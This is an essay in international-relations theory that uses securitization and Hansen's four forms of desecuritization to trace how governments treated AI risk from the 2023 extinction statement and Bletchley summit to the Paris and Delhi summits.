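# Desecuritization of AI risk after the 2025 Paris summit

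## How AI risk came to be treated as a security matter in 2023 and 2024

Desecuritization is the shift of an issue from emergency mode to ordinary political bargaining. Scholars of international relations have applied it to cases as different as Gorbachev's Arctic policy in the late 1980s and Turkey's later relations with Syria and Iran. AI risk may be a newer case. In 2023 and 2024, several governments described frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, as a possible source of catastrophe and set up public bodies to test it. Starting with the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, the leading theme was opportunity, and AI risk lost much of its emergency status.

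That change can be called "desecuritization" only to the extent that AI risk had entered emergency politics before the Paris summit, and it is far from clear how much it had.

### Securitization theory

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out securitization theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Their approach is called the Copenhagen School after the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, to which Buzan and Wæver belonged. Security had traditionally meant the military defence of the state, but in the 1990s a number of scholars wanted it to cover poverty, human rights and the environment as well. The Copenhagen group thought this risky, arguing that calling poverty a security problem invites the state to handle it as it handles security, outside the usual legal and political limits. So they kept the narrow meaning, survival, and asked how an issue comes to count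 as a matter of survival.

The Copenhagen School holds that an issue becomes a security matter when somebody with authority says it is and others agree. The philosopher J. L. Austin had pointed out that some utterances do more than describe. For example, a person who says "I do" at a wedding marries by saying it. Philosophers call such utterances speech acts, and the Copenhagen School counts the declaration of an existential threat as one. The size of the danger does not determine whether an issue is treated as a security matter. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an introductory essay on the school, compares road accidents with terrorism. Road accidents kill far more people each year, yet societies tolerate them, while governments since September 2001 have used terrorism to justify surveillance programmes, the suspension of civil rights and wars.

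The securitizing actor is whoever makes the declaration, usually a minister, a government or another influential member of an elite. The referent object is the thing under threat, and it must have an accepted claim to survive. It is often the state, but in environmental politics it can be the planet's climate or a single local species. An audience, which may be the public or other members of the elite, must then accept both the threat and the need for extraordinary measures against it. These measures go beyond normal rules and procedures, such as special powers, secrecy or the use of force. If the audience refuses, the actor has made only a securitizing move, and the issue is not securitized.

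AI risk can be placed on a scale that runs from non-politicized to politicized to securitized. Non-politicized issues don't interest the public or most politicians. Politicized issues are part of public policy, so governments decide on them and spend money on them under the normal rules while people argue about what to do. Securitized issues sit above or beyond those rules. *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (Hansen, 2012) notes that the 1998 book describes securitization in two ways, as a departure from normal politics and as a more extreme version of politicization. That ambiguity matters for AI because much of what governments did about it in 2023 looks like intense politicization.

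Wæver's 1995 chapter *Securitization and Desecuritization* introduced the two terms as a pair. The Copenhagen School regards desecuritization as the better long-term option because emergency politics closes debate and concentrates power. Some critics disagree, arguing that the climate crisis is so dire that governments ought to securitize it, and anyone who believes AI could end human life has an obvious reason to argue the same about AI. Hansen later divided desecuritization into four forms (stabilization, replacement, rearticulation and silencing), some much less welcome than others.

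### From the extinction statement to Seoul

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a 22-word statement that called for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

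The statement has most of the parts of a securitizing move. Humanity is the referent object, extinction is the existential threat, and the comparison with nuclear war points to a field in which states have long accepted exceptional controls. But the signatories proposed no specific measure. In an open letter two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had called for a six-month pause in training the largest models, but neither the leading companies nor any government adopted the pause.

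In *Extraordinary or ordinary emergency measures*, Floyd (2016) reserves the term "securitizing move" for speakers who can act on the threat themselves or order others to act. She calls what everyone else makes a "securitizing request". By that standard, the scientists made a request to governments. The company heads are harder to classify, because they signed a warning about extinction while continuing training runs they could have stopped.

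The British government had already announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, before the statement appeared, and renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. On 1 and 2 November it hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration together with the European Union. The signatories wrote that frontier models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. They attributed this to misuse and to problems of control, and were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology (quoted in Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*).

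The declaration was the closest that governments came to accepting the scientists' request, but it was considerably weaker. It used the word "catastrophic", which falls short of "existential", and did not use the word "extinction". Its signatories opened with AI's enormous opportunities and recommended a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, which governments would be unlikely to do if they were about to suspend the normal rules.

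On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, President Biden signed executive order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The order's referent object was mostly national security, and the dangers were biotechnology, cyberattacks and damage to critical infrastructure. It imposed duties on private companies under the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, to let the president direct industry towards military needs.

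Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes the resulting duties. Companies had to notify the government of frontier training runs, explain how they protected the models against theft, report very large data centres and share their safety test results. The threshold for a frontier run was 10^26 computing operations, more than anyone had yet used and about five times Belfield's figure for GPT-4, so the duty was aimed at future models. He attributes the regime to governments' "profound national security concerns", above all the fear that future models would help malicious actors build cyber-weapons or even biological weapons.

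Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023, and Japan founded one in February 2024. These technical government bodies test advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyber, chemical or biological attacks. They also do research and work on standards. According to Araujo and colleagues, the British institute had around £100 million until 2030 and dozens of researchers, while the American one had $10 million and about a dozen staff. None of the three had regulatory powers, so they could not keep a model off the market even if they found it dangerous.

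At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to define thresholds of severe risk and publish them by the next summit, in France, but several missed that deadline. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risk below their thresholds. On paper this was the most drastic measure of the period, but it was voluntary, each company set its own thresholds, and no public authority could enforce it. By July 2024 the French hosts were already calling the next meeting the AI Action Summit and placing innovation ahead of safety among their priorities.

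### Which measures broke normal rules

If one sets the declarations aside and looks only at what governments and companies did, the list is short.

| Measure | What it involved | Departure from normal rules |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | A joint statement and a series of summits | None: non-binding diplomacy |
| British, American and Japanese AI safety institutes (2023–2024) | Testing, research and work on standards | None: no regulatory powers |
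| Executive order 14110 (October 2023) | Duties to report training runs, security and test results | Arguable: a wartime law applied to a new subject |
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | Companies' promises to set risk thresholds | None: voluntary |

American export controls on advanced chips were harsher than anything in the table. But they mainly targeted China's access to computing power, and they addressed the danger of a rival state with powerful AI. They are therefore weak evidence of whether governments treated AI itself as the threat.

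The remaining case is the executive order. It is arguably exceptional because the president applied a statute made for military mobilization to software companies in peacetime, without asking Congress for a new law. Floyd distinguishes three situations that count as exceptional in a liberal democracy: parliament passes new laws that are permissible only because of the threat, the executive receives emergency powers, or the state applies its existing emergency legislation or security apparatus to an issue it has not dealt with before. The order fits the third fairly well.

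The argument against calling this securitization is that the order used the Defense Production Act to gather information. It did not let the president seize a model, direct a company's research or stop a training run. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that drug makers and the aviation industry have similar reporting duties, which nobody regards as emergency politics. They think a system in which the government registered, monitored and controlled every AI model above a certain capability would probably need securitization first, but the United States never had such a system. Belfield, who wants regulators to approve frontier training runs in advance and halt those that break the rules, was still presenting both ideas as future steps in September 2024.

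The second argument is better. Although the order's legal basis was unusual, the duty it created was mild, and the government announced it openly, in the language of regulation.

Theorists disagree about how much rule-breaking securitization requires. Floyd shows that the 1998 book gives two answers. One passage lists three components: existential threats, emergency action, and effects on the relations between units "by breaking free of rules". A page earlier, the book says that nobody has to adopt an emergency measure, provided that someone has argued that there is an existential threat. AI risk does not meet the strict version. It comes closer to meeting the lenient one, but mainly because of what scientists argued, since the governments at Bletchley stopped short of calling the threat existential.

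In Floyd's own test, securitization succeeds when an actor identifies a threat that justifies a response, the actor or someone under its orders changes behaviour, and the actor justifies the change by pointing to the threat. The test requires neither an audience nor an existential threat, and the action can be ordinary. By this test, the British and American governments had securitized frontier AI by November 2023, because they had named a danger, founded institutes to deal with it and given the danger as their reason.

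Her version usefully takes officials at their word about what they are doing, but it is too broad for the present question. The political theorist Michael C. Williams asked of an earlier proposal of this kind whether minor regulatory changes would count as securitization as long as someone made them in the language of security. The AI safety institutes are close to the case he had in mind. If setting up a small testing office with no powers counts as securitization, the term no longer distinguishes emergency politics from the ordinary work of an active ministry.

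### Two ways of speaking about AI danger

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied the language used to discuss AI risk. Their study appeared in a journal of the Universidad de los Andes in Colombia, though both work at the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which has an interest in the subject. They collected 25 American speech acts from government institutions, scientific and technical organisations (with a few independent experts), and the press (CNN and *The New York Times*). They used the software Atlas.ti to tag passages with thirty codes, such as "risk", "threat", "adversary" and "regulation". They counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together, then read the passages in their political context.

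Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells sorted the results with a scheme from research on climate policy. Threat-based speech presents direct harm to something valued, often from an identifiable enemy, and justifies exceptional measures. Risk-based speech describes conditions that could lead to harm later and justifies precaution, safety margins and steady regulation. In normal politics, the issue is one good to trade off against others. Some scholars consider risk-based speech a separate logic, which they call "riskification". Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells count it as a second kind of securitization, which makes their title sound stronger than some of their evidence.

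Government texts differed in whether they emphasized regulation or militarization. In Biden's executive order, "risk" accounted for 42.24% of all codings and "regulation" for 20.32%, against 1.60% for "militarization". In the 2019 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, "militarization" accounted for 10.67% and "regulation" for 3.34%. The report also contained 696 references to China. Two of the 25 speech acts had no security grammar, including a September 2024 address by Secretary of State Antony Blinken on AI and sustainable development.

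Scientists mostly spoke of danger to humanity as a whole. This is called macrosecuritization, in which one global threat takes in many smaller security concerns. One paper classes the extinction statement as threat-based, but the statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists, as risk-based. In the Dialogues' statements, scientists warned of catastrophic and even existential danger and asked for research and international governance, but not for emergency powers.

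The code "catastrophic" appeared with "control" 41 times, with "regulation" 19 times, and never with "militarization". "Adversary" appeared with "militarization" 18 times and with "regulation" once. In this corpus, then, the people who worried about catastrophe and the people who worried about China largely had separate discussions, and only the second group used the language of a security establishment.

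The study's count of the word "security" cannot show how common such talk was in Washington generally, because the authors searched for government documents that dealt with AI in connection with national security, technological risk or emerging threats. Some of the clearest threat-based government texts concern military competition and date from 2019 and 2020, before ChatGPT and the extinction statement. The authors suspect that the party in power made a difference, with threats more prominent under Trump and risks under Biden, but they call this inconclusive. Word counts also cannot show whether audiences accepted what the documents said.

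### How far AI risk had entered emergency politics by the end of 2024

In 2023 and 2024, "AI security" referred both to the danger that AI might pose to everybody, through misuse or loss of control, and to the danger that a rival might get ahead in developing it.

Catastrophic AI risk never became fully securitized. Scientists asked governments in very strong terms to treat it as a security threat, and governments accepted a softened version. They included the word "catastrophic" in a declaration that the United States and China both signed, and they funded testing. Almost no extraordinary measures followed. No official in the United States, Britain or the European Union stopped a training run because the model might be too dangerous, and the one law with emergency origins was used to collect reports. On the Copenhagen School's scale, the issue moved quickly from the edge of politics to near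 the top of the politicized range, and the executive order perhaps brought it to the threshold of securitization. The EU used ordinary legislation from the beginning, and its AI Office began work in 2024 under the newly adopted AI Act.

The rivalry with China had been securitized further than AI risk. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite the late political scientist Nathan Sears, who argued that states fail to securitize threats to humanity because great powers put their own strength ahead of the common danger whenever the two conflict. American politics in late 2024 offered some support for this. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence sooner. This was the most plainly exceptional measure that any official American body proposed that year, and it would have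 sped up development of the technology that the scientists of May 2023 had warned about.

Governments that wanted to stop treating AI risk as an emergency after 2024 had less to undo than the language of the Bletchley summit suggested. They had one executive order to revoke. The rest was summit rhetoric, voluntary promises and a few small institutes whose mandates a minister could rewrite.

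## Hansen's four ways an issue leaves security politics

When a government revokes an order or rewrites an institute's mandate, the change is public, but it is harder to tell what has become of the danger behind it. Officials may have found a way to deal with the danger, handed it to a regulator, started to worry more about something else, or just stopped mentioning it. The word "desecuritization" covers all four, so on its own it is not very informative.

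Hansen, a professor of international relations at the University of Copenhagen, wrote her 2012 article partly because scholars were using "desecuritization" in ways that seemed to contradict one another. Bülent Aras and Rabia Karakaya Polat applied it to Turkey, which had replaced one set of enemies with another. Kristian Åtland applied it to the Soviet Arctic, where an issue returned to normal politics and no new threat appeared. Megan MacKenzie used it to criticize the treatment of women who had fought in Sierra Leone's civil war and then missed out on the money and attention that went to the men. Hansen took each usage to rest on its own idea of politics and sorted them into four forms, without trying to settle which was correct.

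Hansen compares the forms by whether people can argue openly about the issue afterwards and by what happens to the friend-enemy distinction. Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist, considered this distinction basic to politics. He held that no community can exist without dividing those who belong from those who threaten it. The Copenhagen School draws a good deal on Schmitt for its idea of security, but it denies that all politics works this way. Wæver's own view is closer to that of Hannah Arendt, who saw politics as people debating and acting together as equals.

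| Form | What happens to the issue | Public debate | Friend-enemy distinction | Hansen's question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilization | People discuss it in terms other than security while the larger conflict remains | Opens slowly | Remains, but each side accepts the other as legitimate | Does a calmer conflict prop up an unjust order? |
| Replacement | It leaves security politics while another issue enters | Opens on the old issue, may close on the new one | Shifts to a new target | Is the new threat different in kind, or only a new enemy in the old role? |
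| Rearticulation | A political solution moves it into normal politics | Opens | Weakens or dissolves | Will the solution last, and does it meet the original grievances? |
| Silencing | It drops out of security discourse and out of public decision | Closes | Persists for others (in Sierra Leone, the male fighters) | Can the people affected enter the debate at all? |

### The cases behind the forms

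Wæver devised the concept of desecuritization with stabilization in mind. In the late 1980s he was a security expert and peace activist in Denmark, and he wanted dissidents and social movements in Eastern Europe to be able to change their societies without their rulers treating them as a security threat. He saw no prospect of solving the East-West conflict, only of managing it, and he thought communist governments would tolerate change only if they felt the West recognized their position. In the Helsinki process, the long East-West negotiations that began in the 1970s, Western governments and campaigners spoke of détente and human rights instead of security. They hoped to reassure Eastern governments and so give their critics more room.

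This strategy was partly conservative. Wæver thought that governments should not directly support opposition movements on the other side, and that countries would damage détente if they left their alliances unilaterally. Because the conflict remained, either side could return to the language of security.

By 2012 this form had almost dropped out of the literature, but Hansen thinks it may still fit some disputes over minorities. After the Cold War, the position of Hungarian minorities in neighbouring countries stopped being a security issue. Then Hungary gave citizenship to thousands of ethnic Hungarians abroad, and in early 2011 Slovakia objected to this as nationalist, or even as a step towards claiming territory. This quarrel is less surprising if mutual accommodation had only pushed the problem into the background than if the two countries had solved it.

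Andreas Behnke built a general theory of replacement on Schmitt's work. If a community needs an enemy to exist, a threat that no longer stirs people's imaginations will give way to one that does. Societies can then replace one security issue with another but never leave security politics. Aras and Polat found something like this in Turkey, which stopped treating its relations with Syria and Iran as security problems while northern Iraq was becoming one. Pinar Bilgin found it in Turkish politics after 1999, when some groups presented other issues as security problems and offered membership of the European Union as the solution.

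But Bilgin does not claim that this had to happen, and the examples are weaker evidence for Behnke's theory than they might seem. Governments change their lists of threats all the time, so one can nearly always find a new threat to pair with one that was dropped. Even if replacement is common, the examples don't show that it is inevitable.

Replacements also differ in kind. Wæver argued that Europe after the Cold War treated its own past as the threat, and that fear of a return to war between European states helped keep them at peace. Hansen distinguishes this from replacing one hostile state with another, because a society that fears its own past has to examine its own conduct. She is less sure that a past can serve as an enemy in Schmitt's sense.

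Hansen draws on Åtland's study of the Murmansk Initiative to illustrate rearticulation. Mikhail Gorbachev launched the initiative in 1987 to take non-military matters in the Arctic off the Soviet national security agenda and return them to normal politics. He was recasting the whole East-West conflict at the time, so the initiative changed more than vocabulary. Hansen adds the border between Denmark and Germany, which was a cause of war in 1848 and 1864. A referendum in 1920, and later the two countries' policies towards their minorities, made the border a matter of ordinary politics, and today it is hardly a political issue. Neither minority sought a new threat to its identity, which is some evidence against Behnke.

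Hansen points out that the Soviet system was economically and politically bankrupt when Gorbachev changed course, and that Germany accepted the referendum after losing a world war. Rearticulation can thus result from weakness or pressure rather than from reason overcoming fear. It can also be reversed, because politicians can always revive an old conflict. Where a supposed solution has left the original grievances untouched, she suspects that it is closer to silencing.

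Silencing comes from MacKenzie's work on Sierra Leone. After the civil war, international agencies and their local partners feared that male ex-combatants might start the fighting again, so they funded programmes to return these men to civilian life. They described the women as "abductees, camp followers, domestic workers, and sex slaves", which classed them as victims rather than soldiers. Because the women were not seen as a threat, they did not get the same help as the men.

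### Why nobody can declare a threat over

A minister can try to securitize an issue by announcing a threat, but can't desecuritize it by announcing that the threat is over. Suppose a minister says, "AI is hereby no longer a threat to humanity." Listeners now have to consider whether AI is a threat to humanity, and the minister has claimed the authority to decide. Hansen argues that such a statement still uses the language and logic of security, even though it denies the danger.

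What speakers can do is talk about the issue as something else and go on doing so. Hansen rejects the idea that this happens in two steps, with everybody first agreeing that the threat has gone and then dropping the subject. In her view, people make the other side unthreatening by the way they speak of it and deal with it. (Whether this has to be a gradual fading away or can be a deliberate move is a separate dispute.)

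No single speech can therefore prove that an issue has left security politics. The evidence has to come from a series of documents and decisions. Even then, the absence of alarming words can be misleading, so one has to look at what politicians and officials do as well as what they write. Some politicians choose mild language because they think the audience will accept it more readily. They may say, for instance, that immigrants are "better helped in their own environments" while the government still polices its borders as if immigration were a threat. In other cases, a securitization is so well established that officials continue the exceptional measures without needing to argue for them or mention the danger.

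Hansen also distinguishes three levels at which her forms apply. At the first level, they describe what a theorist believes about politics in general, such as Behnke's belief that every community needs an enemy. No case can confirm or refute such a belief. At the second, they describe the trajectory of a particular issue, and at the third, they raise the moral and political questions in the last column of the table. The analysis of AI policy here is at the second level.

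Behnke's view is about politics in general, so someone who shares it can still find that politicians solved a particular problem. They would just expect a new enemy to appear elsewhere. Similarly, a clear case of replacement in AI policy would not show that Behnke is right about politics in general.

The forms are ideal types, simplified models that real cases match only roughly, and one case may combine several. The quarrel between China and the Soviet Union is an example. Bourbeau and Vuori, in *Security, Resilience, and Desecuritization*, describe how Mao Zedong presented Soviet "revisionism" in the 1960s as a threat to the survival of the Chinese Communist Party. Relations improved in the 1980s, but Bourbeau and Vuori see an overall desecuritization only after the Soviet Union fell, and they classify it as rearticulation. China and Russia formed a "strategic partnership" in 1996. They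 also came to treat terrorism, separatism and religious extremism as shared threats within the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a regional security body. This looks at least partly like replacement, since the former enemies now had new enemies in common.

Hansen thinks others are unlikely to find a case outside the four forms, "at least at the moment", but she invites them to look for new forms.

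### Four questions to ask of a document or decision

Hansen gives definitions and leaves the procedure to others. One can turn her definitions into four questions:

1. Do officials still name the danger?
2. Has another threat taken its place?
3. Has anyone offered a political remedy?
4. Does an unresolved conflict remain in the background?

An issue has been silenced only if public debate and public decisions about it have both stopped while somebody remains exposed to the danger. When officials stop naming the danger, the issue may have been silenced, but a regulator may also be handling it under a technical title, in which case it has just moved to the regulator.

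A new issue counts as a replacement only if people present it as a threat. A government that stops talking about catastrophe and starts talking about economic growth has not securitized growth unless it also claims that the nation's survival depends on growth and that this justifies exceptional measures.

A remedy counts as rearticulation only if it addresses the danger that people originally raised. If they feared losing control of advanced AI, even a good consumer privacy law would not count.

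The question about an unresolved conflict is probably the easiest to get wrong. Hansen means a conflict between parties who could turn hostile again, such as the two blocs in the Cold War, not a hazard that nobody has removed. If every surviving hazard counted, nearly every case of silencing would also look like stabilization.

These questions are easier to follow in a case unrelated to AI. In 1993 the first Clinton administration declared environmental security a national security issue, and by the end of George W. Bush's presidency it had vanished from the government's agenda. Floyd, in *Security and the Environment*, used this rise and fall to revise securitization theory. Her chapter on the decline, *The Bush administrations and environmental security* (2010), starts with the observation that a new president inherits the previous one's budget, structures, commitments and staff. The Bush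 administration inherited environmental security programmes in this way, ended those it could, and changed those that were too well established to end. The Pentagon had an office for environmental security under a deputy under secretary of defense, and the administration renamed it the office for "Installations and Environment".

Officials kept the word "environment" in the title but dropped "security". The new title listed the environment alongside the Pentagon's buildings and land, as another responsibility of a large property owner.

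Terrorism had arrived as a new threat, and it dominated the administration's first national security strategy, which appeared in September 2002. But according to Floyd, the administration had a different attitude to environmental security from the outset, months before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The war on terror may have made it easier to forget the environment, but it cannot have been the original reason for doing so. The case partly fits Hansen's definition of replacement, which requires only that one issue leaves as another enters, and it shows that a replacement can reveal little about why the first issue left.

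The renaming and the closures offered no political remedy. No conflict between parties remained in the background either, because environmental security in this case had no enemy who might come back. A hazard did remain, including Cold War pollution on and around American bases.

The answers point mainly to silencing, with an element of replacement. Hansen agrees at least with the direction of the move, since she cites Floyd's study as evidence that an issue can go straight from security politics to being depoliticized. She considers this rare, because people do not easily forget a danger that leaders have publicly announced. But she does not list the case under silencing. To classify it that way, we would also have to show that somebody lost out, most likely people who lived near polluted bases.

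A University of Birmingham profile of Floyd describes the Clinton administration's environmental security policy as little more than the defence department cleaning up Cold War contamination at its bases. If so, much of what disappeared under Bush was a grand label that the government had put on a modest programme. Several governments labelled modest AI programmes in a similar way in 2023.

### Objections to the typology

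The main objection to counting silencing as desecuritization, which Hansen raises herself, is that a silenced issue never reaches ordinary political bargaining, where desecuritization is supposed to lead. At one point she suggests that it might be best to limit the term to moves into open politics, which would exclude both the Sierra Leone and Pentagon cases. The concept could also be stretched until it is useless. Most things have never been security issues, and it would be silly to say that they have all been desecuritized.

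Hansen keeps silencing as a form because the women in Sierra Leone had belonged to the armed forces during the war, which everyone treated as a security matter, and somebody actively left them out afterwards. It is therefore reasonable to call an issue silenced only if it once had a place in security politics and people then excluded it. AI risk only just meets the first half of this condition, through the extinction statement and the Bletchley Declaration. Whether anyone then excluded it has to be established from the documents.

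Silence is not always harmful, either. Hansen imagines an affordable cure for HIV/AIDS that turns the disease into a technical matter for health officials. Keeping it out of political debate might then protect the funding and prevent old fears about infected people from coming back. Her contrasting example is Yugoslavia, where the state repressed the memory of atrocities that Serbian and Croatian forces had committed in the Second World War. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, politicians used those atrocities to rally people against their neighbours. Hansen thinks the long silence may have made it easier to securitize these conflicts again, though she is wary of the popular idea that the Cold War merely "froze" them.

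In *(De)securitisation dilemmas* (2018), Jonathan Luke Austin and Philippe Beaulieu-Brossard argue that securitizing and desecuritizing moves often happen at once, whereas the usual account has an issue first enter security politics and later leave it. Hansen's own material on Sierra Leone supports them, because the same agencies treated the men as a danger and the women as harmless, at the same time and in the same programmes. Bourbeau and Vuori, who also object to the fixed sequence, cite Jaap de Wilde's observation that people sometimes resist one securitizing move by emphasizing a competing threat. Doing so takes one issue out of security politics and puts another in at the same time.

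The four forms survive this objection, but analysts have to apply them to one danger at a time, and to a particular referent object. In the same speech, a politician may play down the risk that AI systems escape human control and play up the risk that a rival state builds them first, so it makes little sense to ask whether the speech as a whole securitizes or desecuritizes AI.

### Whether desecuritization is desirable

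Wæver generally advised "less security, more politics", but he wrote that prospects are occasionally so worrying that "responsibility will entail securitisation in order to block the worst". He rejected the idea that any test could identify these occasions, because every political situation is unique and somebody has to choose and answer for the choice.

Wæver's critics think his preference for desecuritization is badly grounded. Jef Huysmans calls it technical and managerial because Wæver recommends desecuritization as the more "effective" way to handle problems. Hansen replies that the Danish word *effektiv* also suggests something that enables people to act, and that Wæver had openly political aims in the 1980s. Claudia Aradau objects that the theory pays too little attention to politics, and she prefers to speak of emancipation. In debates about sex trafficking, she would have people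 talk about "workers" instead of "victims" or "migrants". She cares about the standing people gain once an issue is no longer treated as a security matter.

Floyd makes the simplest objection to a general preference for desecuritization, which is that neither securitization nor desecuritization always has the same results. In *Towards a consequentialist evaluation of security* (2007), she divides both into positive and negative kinds and judges each case by its consequences. The Copenhagen School expects desecuritization to open up debate, but at the Pentagon it was followed by less debate, so a general preference for it would have favored the wrong outcome there.

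This seems right, but it is hard to apply to AI. The consequence that matters most is a catastrophe that has not happened and may never happen. People who disagree about how likely it is will also disagree about whether it was good that governments calmed down, and no study of summit declarations will settle that. It is therefore better to classify a case before judging it. This takes some effort with silencing, because the word sounds like an accusation.

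### Applying the forms to AI

No published work appears to have applied Hansen's four forms to AI, so other scholars have not yet had a chance to criticize the classification used here.

Existing work on AI mostly examines how the issue enters security politics. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares the United States, the European Union and China, and argues that they describe AI's dangers in similar terms but govern it in very different ways because their institutions interpret the same threats differently. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) predicts that speakers will find it easier to securitize a hypothetical AI with power over whole civilizations than today's commercial products. People know from experience that the products are useful but limited, and can check warnings against that experience, which they can't do for a hypothetical system. The paper counts visa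 limits on Chinese AI researchers among the successful securitizations.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells come closest to discussing how AI might leave security politics. They recommend that governments bring AI into conventional policymaking and stop routinely resorting to securitization. They are arguing for desecuritization without using the word. In Hansen's terms, they are arguing for rearticulation, because they want regulation that manages the risk.

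AI poses a further difficulty of its own, because three of the four forms presuppose an issue that is already a security matter, and AI risk had at most reached that threshold by the end of 2024. Bourbeau and Vuori offer a way around this by arguing that people can make desecuritizing moves before a securitization has succeeded, to keep an issue off the security agenda. They call one kind of these moves "pre-emptive desecuritization as rebuttal". They also place stabilization among the moves that keep an issue off the agenda, whereas replacement, rearticulation and silencing start from an issue that is already on it.

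Strictly speaking, much of what governments did after 2024 may have been a rebuttal of the scientists' warnings. Hansen's forms can still describe what happened to the issue, whether it passed to a regulator or a technical body, was displaced by another threat, or dropped out of discussion. But a small change of wording at a summit is weaker evidence than Gorbachev's change of policy in the Arctic.

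## Silencing of extreme risk at the Paris and Delhi summits

The Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025 differed from earlier summits in more than its wording. The French hosts chose a new name and programme, invited far more guests, and decided which subjects would be discussed in the main hall. These choices are better evidence than the final statement alone, because they let us compare what governments signed with what people spent the week discussing.

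### From safety to action

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), governments resolved to keep cooperating through "future international AI Safety Summits". They soon dropped the word "safety". On 21 May 2024, the leaders who signed *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Government, 2024) already looked forward to an "AI Action Summit" in France. Britain and the United States were among them, so both knew of the new name in advance.

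In *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Laura Caroli takes "action" to mean the adoption of AI. The British had limited the Bletchley summit to 100 people from about 30 countries. The French brought in more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, including several dozen heads of state. The French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *AI Action Summit* lists the official objectives as wide access to safe and reliable AI, more environmentally friendly AI, and effective and inclusive global governance. The programme had five themes, none with "safety" in its title: public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance.

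The biggest announcements were about investment. President Macron presented €109 billion in private funding for French AI, and the European Commission followed with a plan to invest €200 billion in the EU, with most of the money coming from companies.

The International AI Safety Report, the main scientific product of the earlier summits, was also intended for the Paris summit. Governments had commissioned it at Bletchley, and in Seoul their ministers asked for the final version before the French summit. Yoshua Bengio coordinated the work, which involved over a hundred people, and the report came out on schedule in January 2025, but the hosts did not feature it prominently.

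### Whether the hosts "excised" risk

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who counts himself part of the AI safety community, wrote in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that discussions of risk were "not so much deprioritised as excised". He wrote the commentary for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. Participating organisations hastily arranged their own sessions on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around Paris. The safety report was discussed in a back room. The opening speaker told delegates that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction.

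Other accounts support most of this. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, describe banners in the main hall promoting "AI Science, not Science Fiction" and say the programme had no slot for companies to report on the frameworks they had promised in Seoul. Campos and Touzet share Ó hÉigeartaigh's concerns, so their account is not fully independent. But Caroli, who writes more neutrally, also found that no company presented its framework and that companies used the stage to show new products.

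The slogan on the banners is ambiguous. The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* describes a shift "from science fiction to reality" when explaining how the organisers wanted to make AI less mysterious to the public. That could be a dismissal of extinction warnings, but it could equally be ordinary promotional language.

"Excised" is fair for the main programme, but some side events did cover risk. Caroli counts around 100 side events over about ten days. The French government organised some of them, and some dealt with frontier AI and loss of human control. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University, said in The Cipher Brief's *At Paris AI Summit, Speed V. Risk* that he had attended "quite a few official side events" about risk and had seen some progress there on mechanisms for reporting AI incidents. He said risks were "pushed off to the side", which describes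 the week as a whole well.

### What governments signed

The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) has six short numbered sections. It uses "safety" four times, once in the name of the Bletchley summit, and "safe" twice, in lists of adjectives such as "ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025), a milder account of the summit, takes such passages as evidence that safety was still part of the agenda.

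Most of the Paris statement's mentions of safety are in one paragraph under the phrase "Trust and Safety", which is also what internet companies call the departments that police harmful content. The signatories commended the work of Bletchley and Seoul, noted the voluntary commitments from those meetings, and promised to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity". They named no other risks, such as weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. At Bletchley, governments had called it "especially urgent" to understand the risks of frontier AI. In Paris they spoke of urgency once, about narrowing inequalities and helping developing countries build AI capacity.

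India hosted the next summit in February 2026. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it was the fourth in the series and the first in the Global South. The declaration, published with its list of endorsers (AI Impact Summit, 2026), does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "harm", and uses "voluntary" ten times. In its paragraph on security, the signatories agreed that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The Bletchley signatories had called "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" "especially urgent", though the Delhi drafters may not have worked from that text.

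The same wording was already in a draft that EU delegations received nine days before the signing (Council of the European Union, *AI Impact Summit Declaration*, 2026), so the paragraph was not a last-minute compromise either.

| Text | Catastrophic harm or loss of control | Thresholds or tests | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
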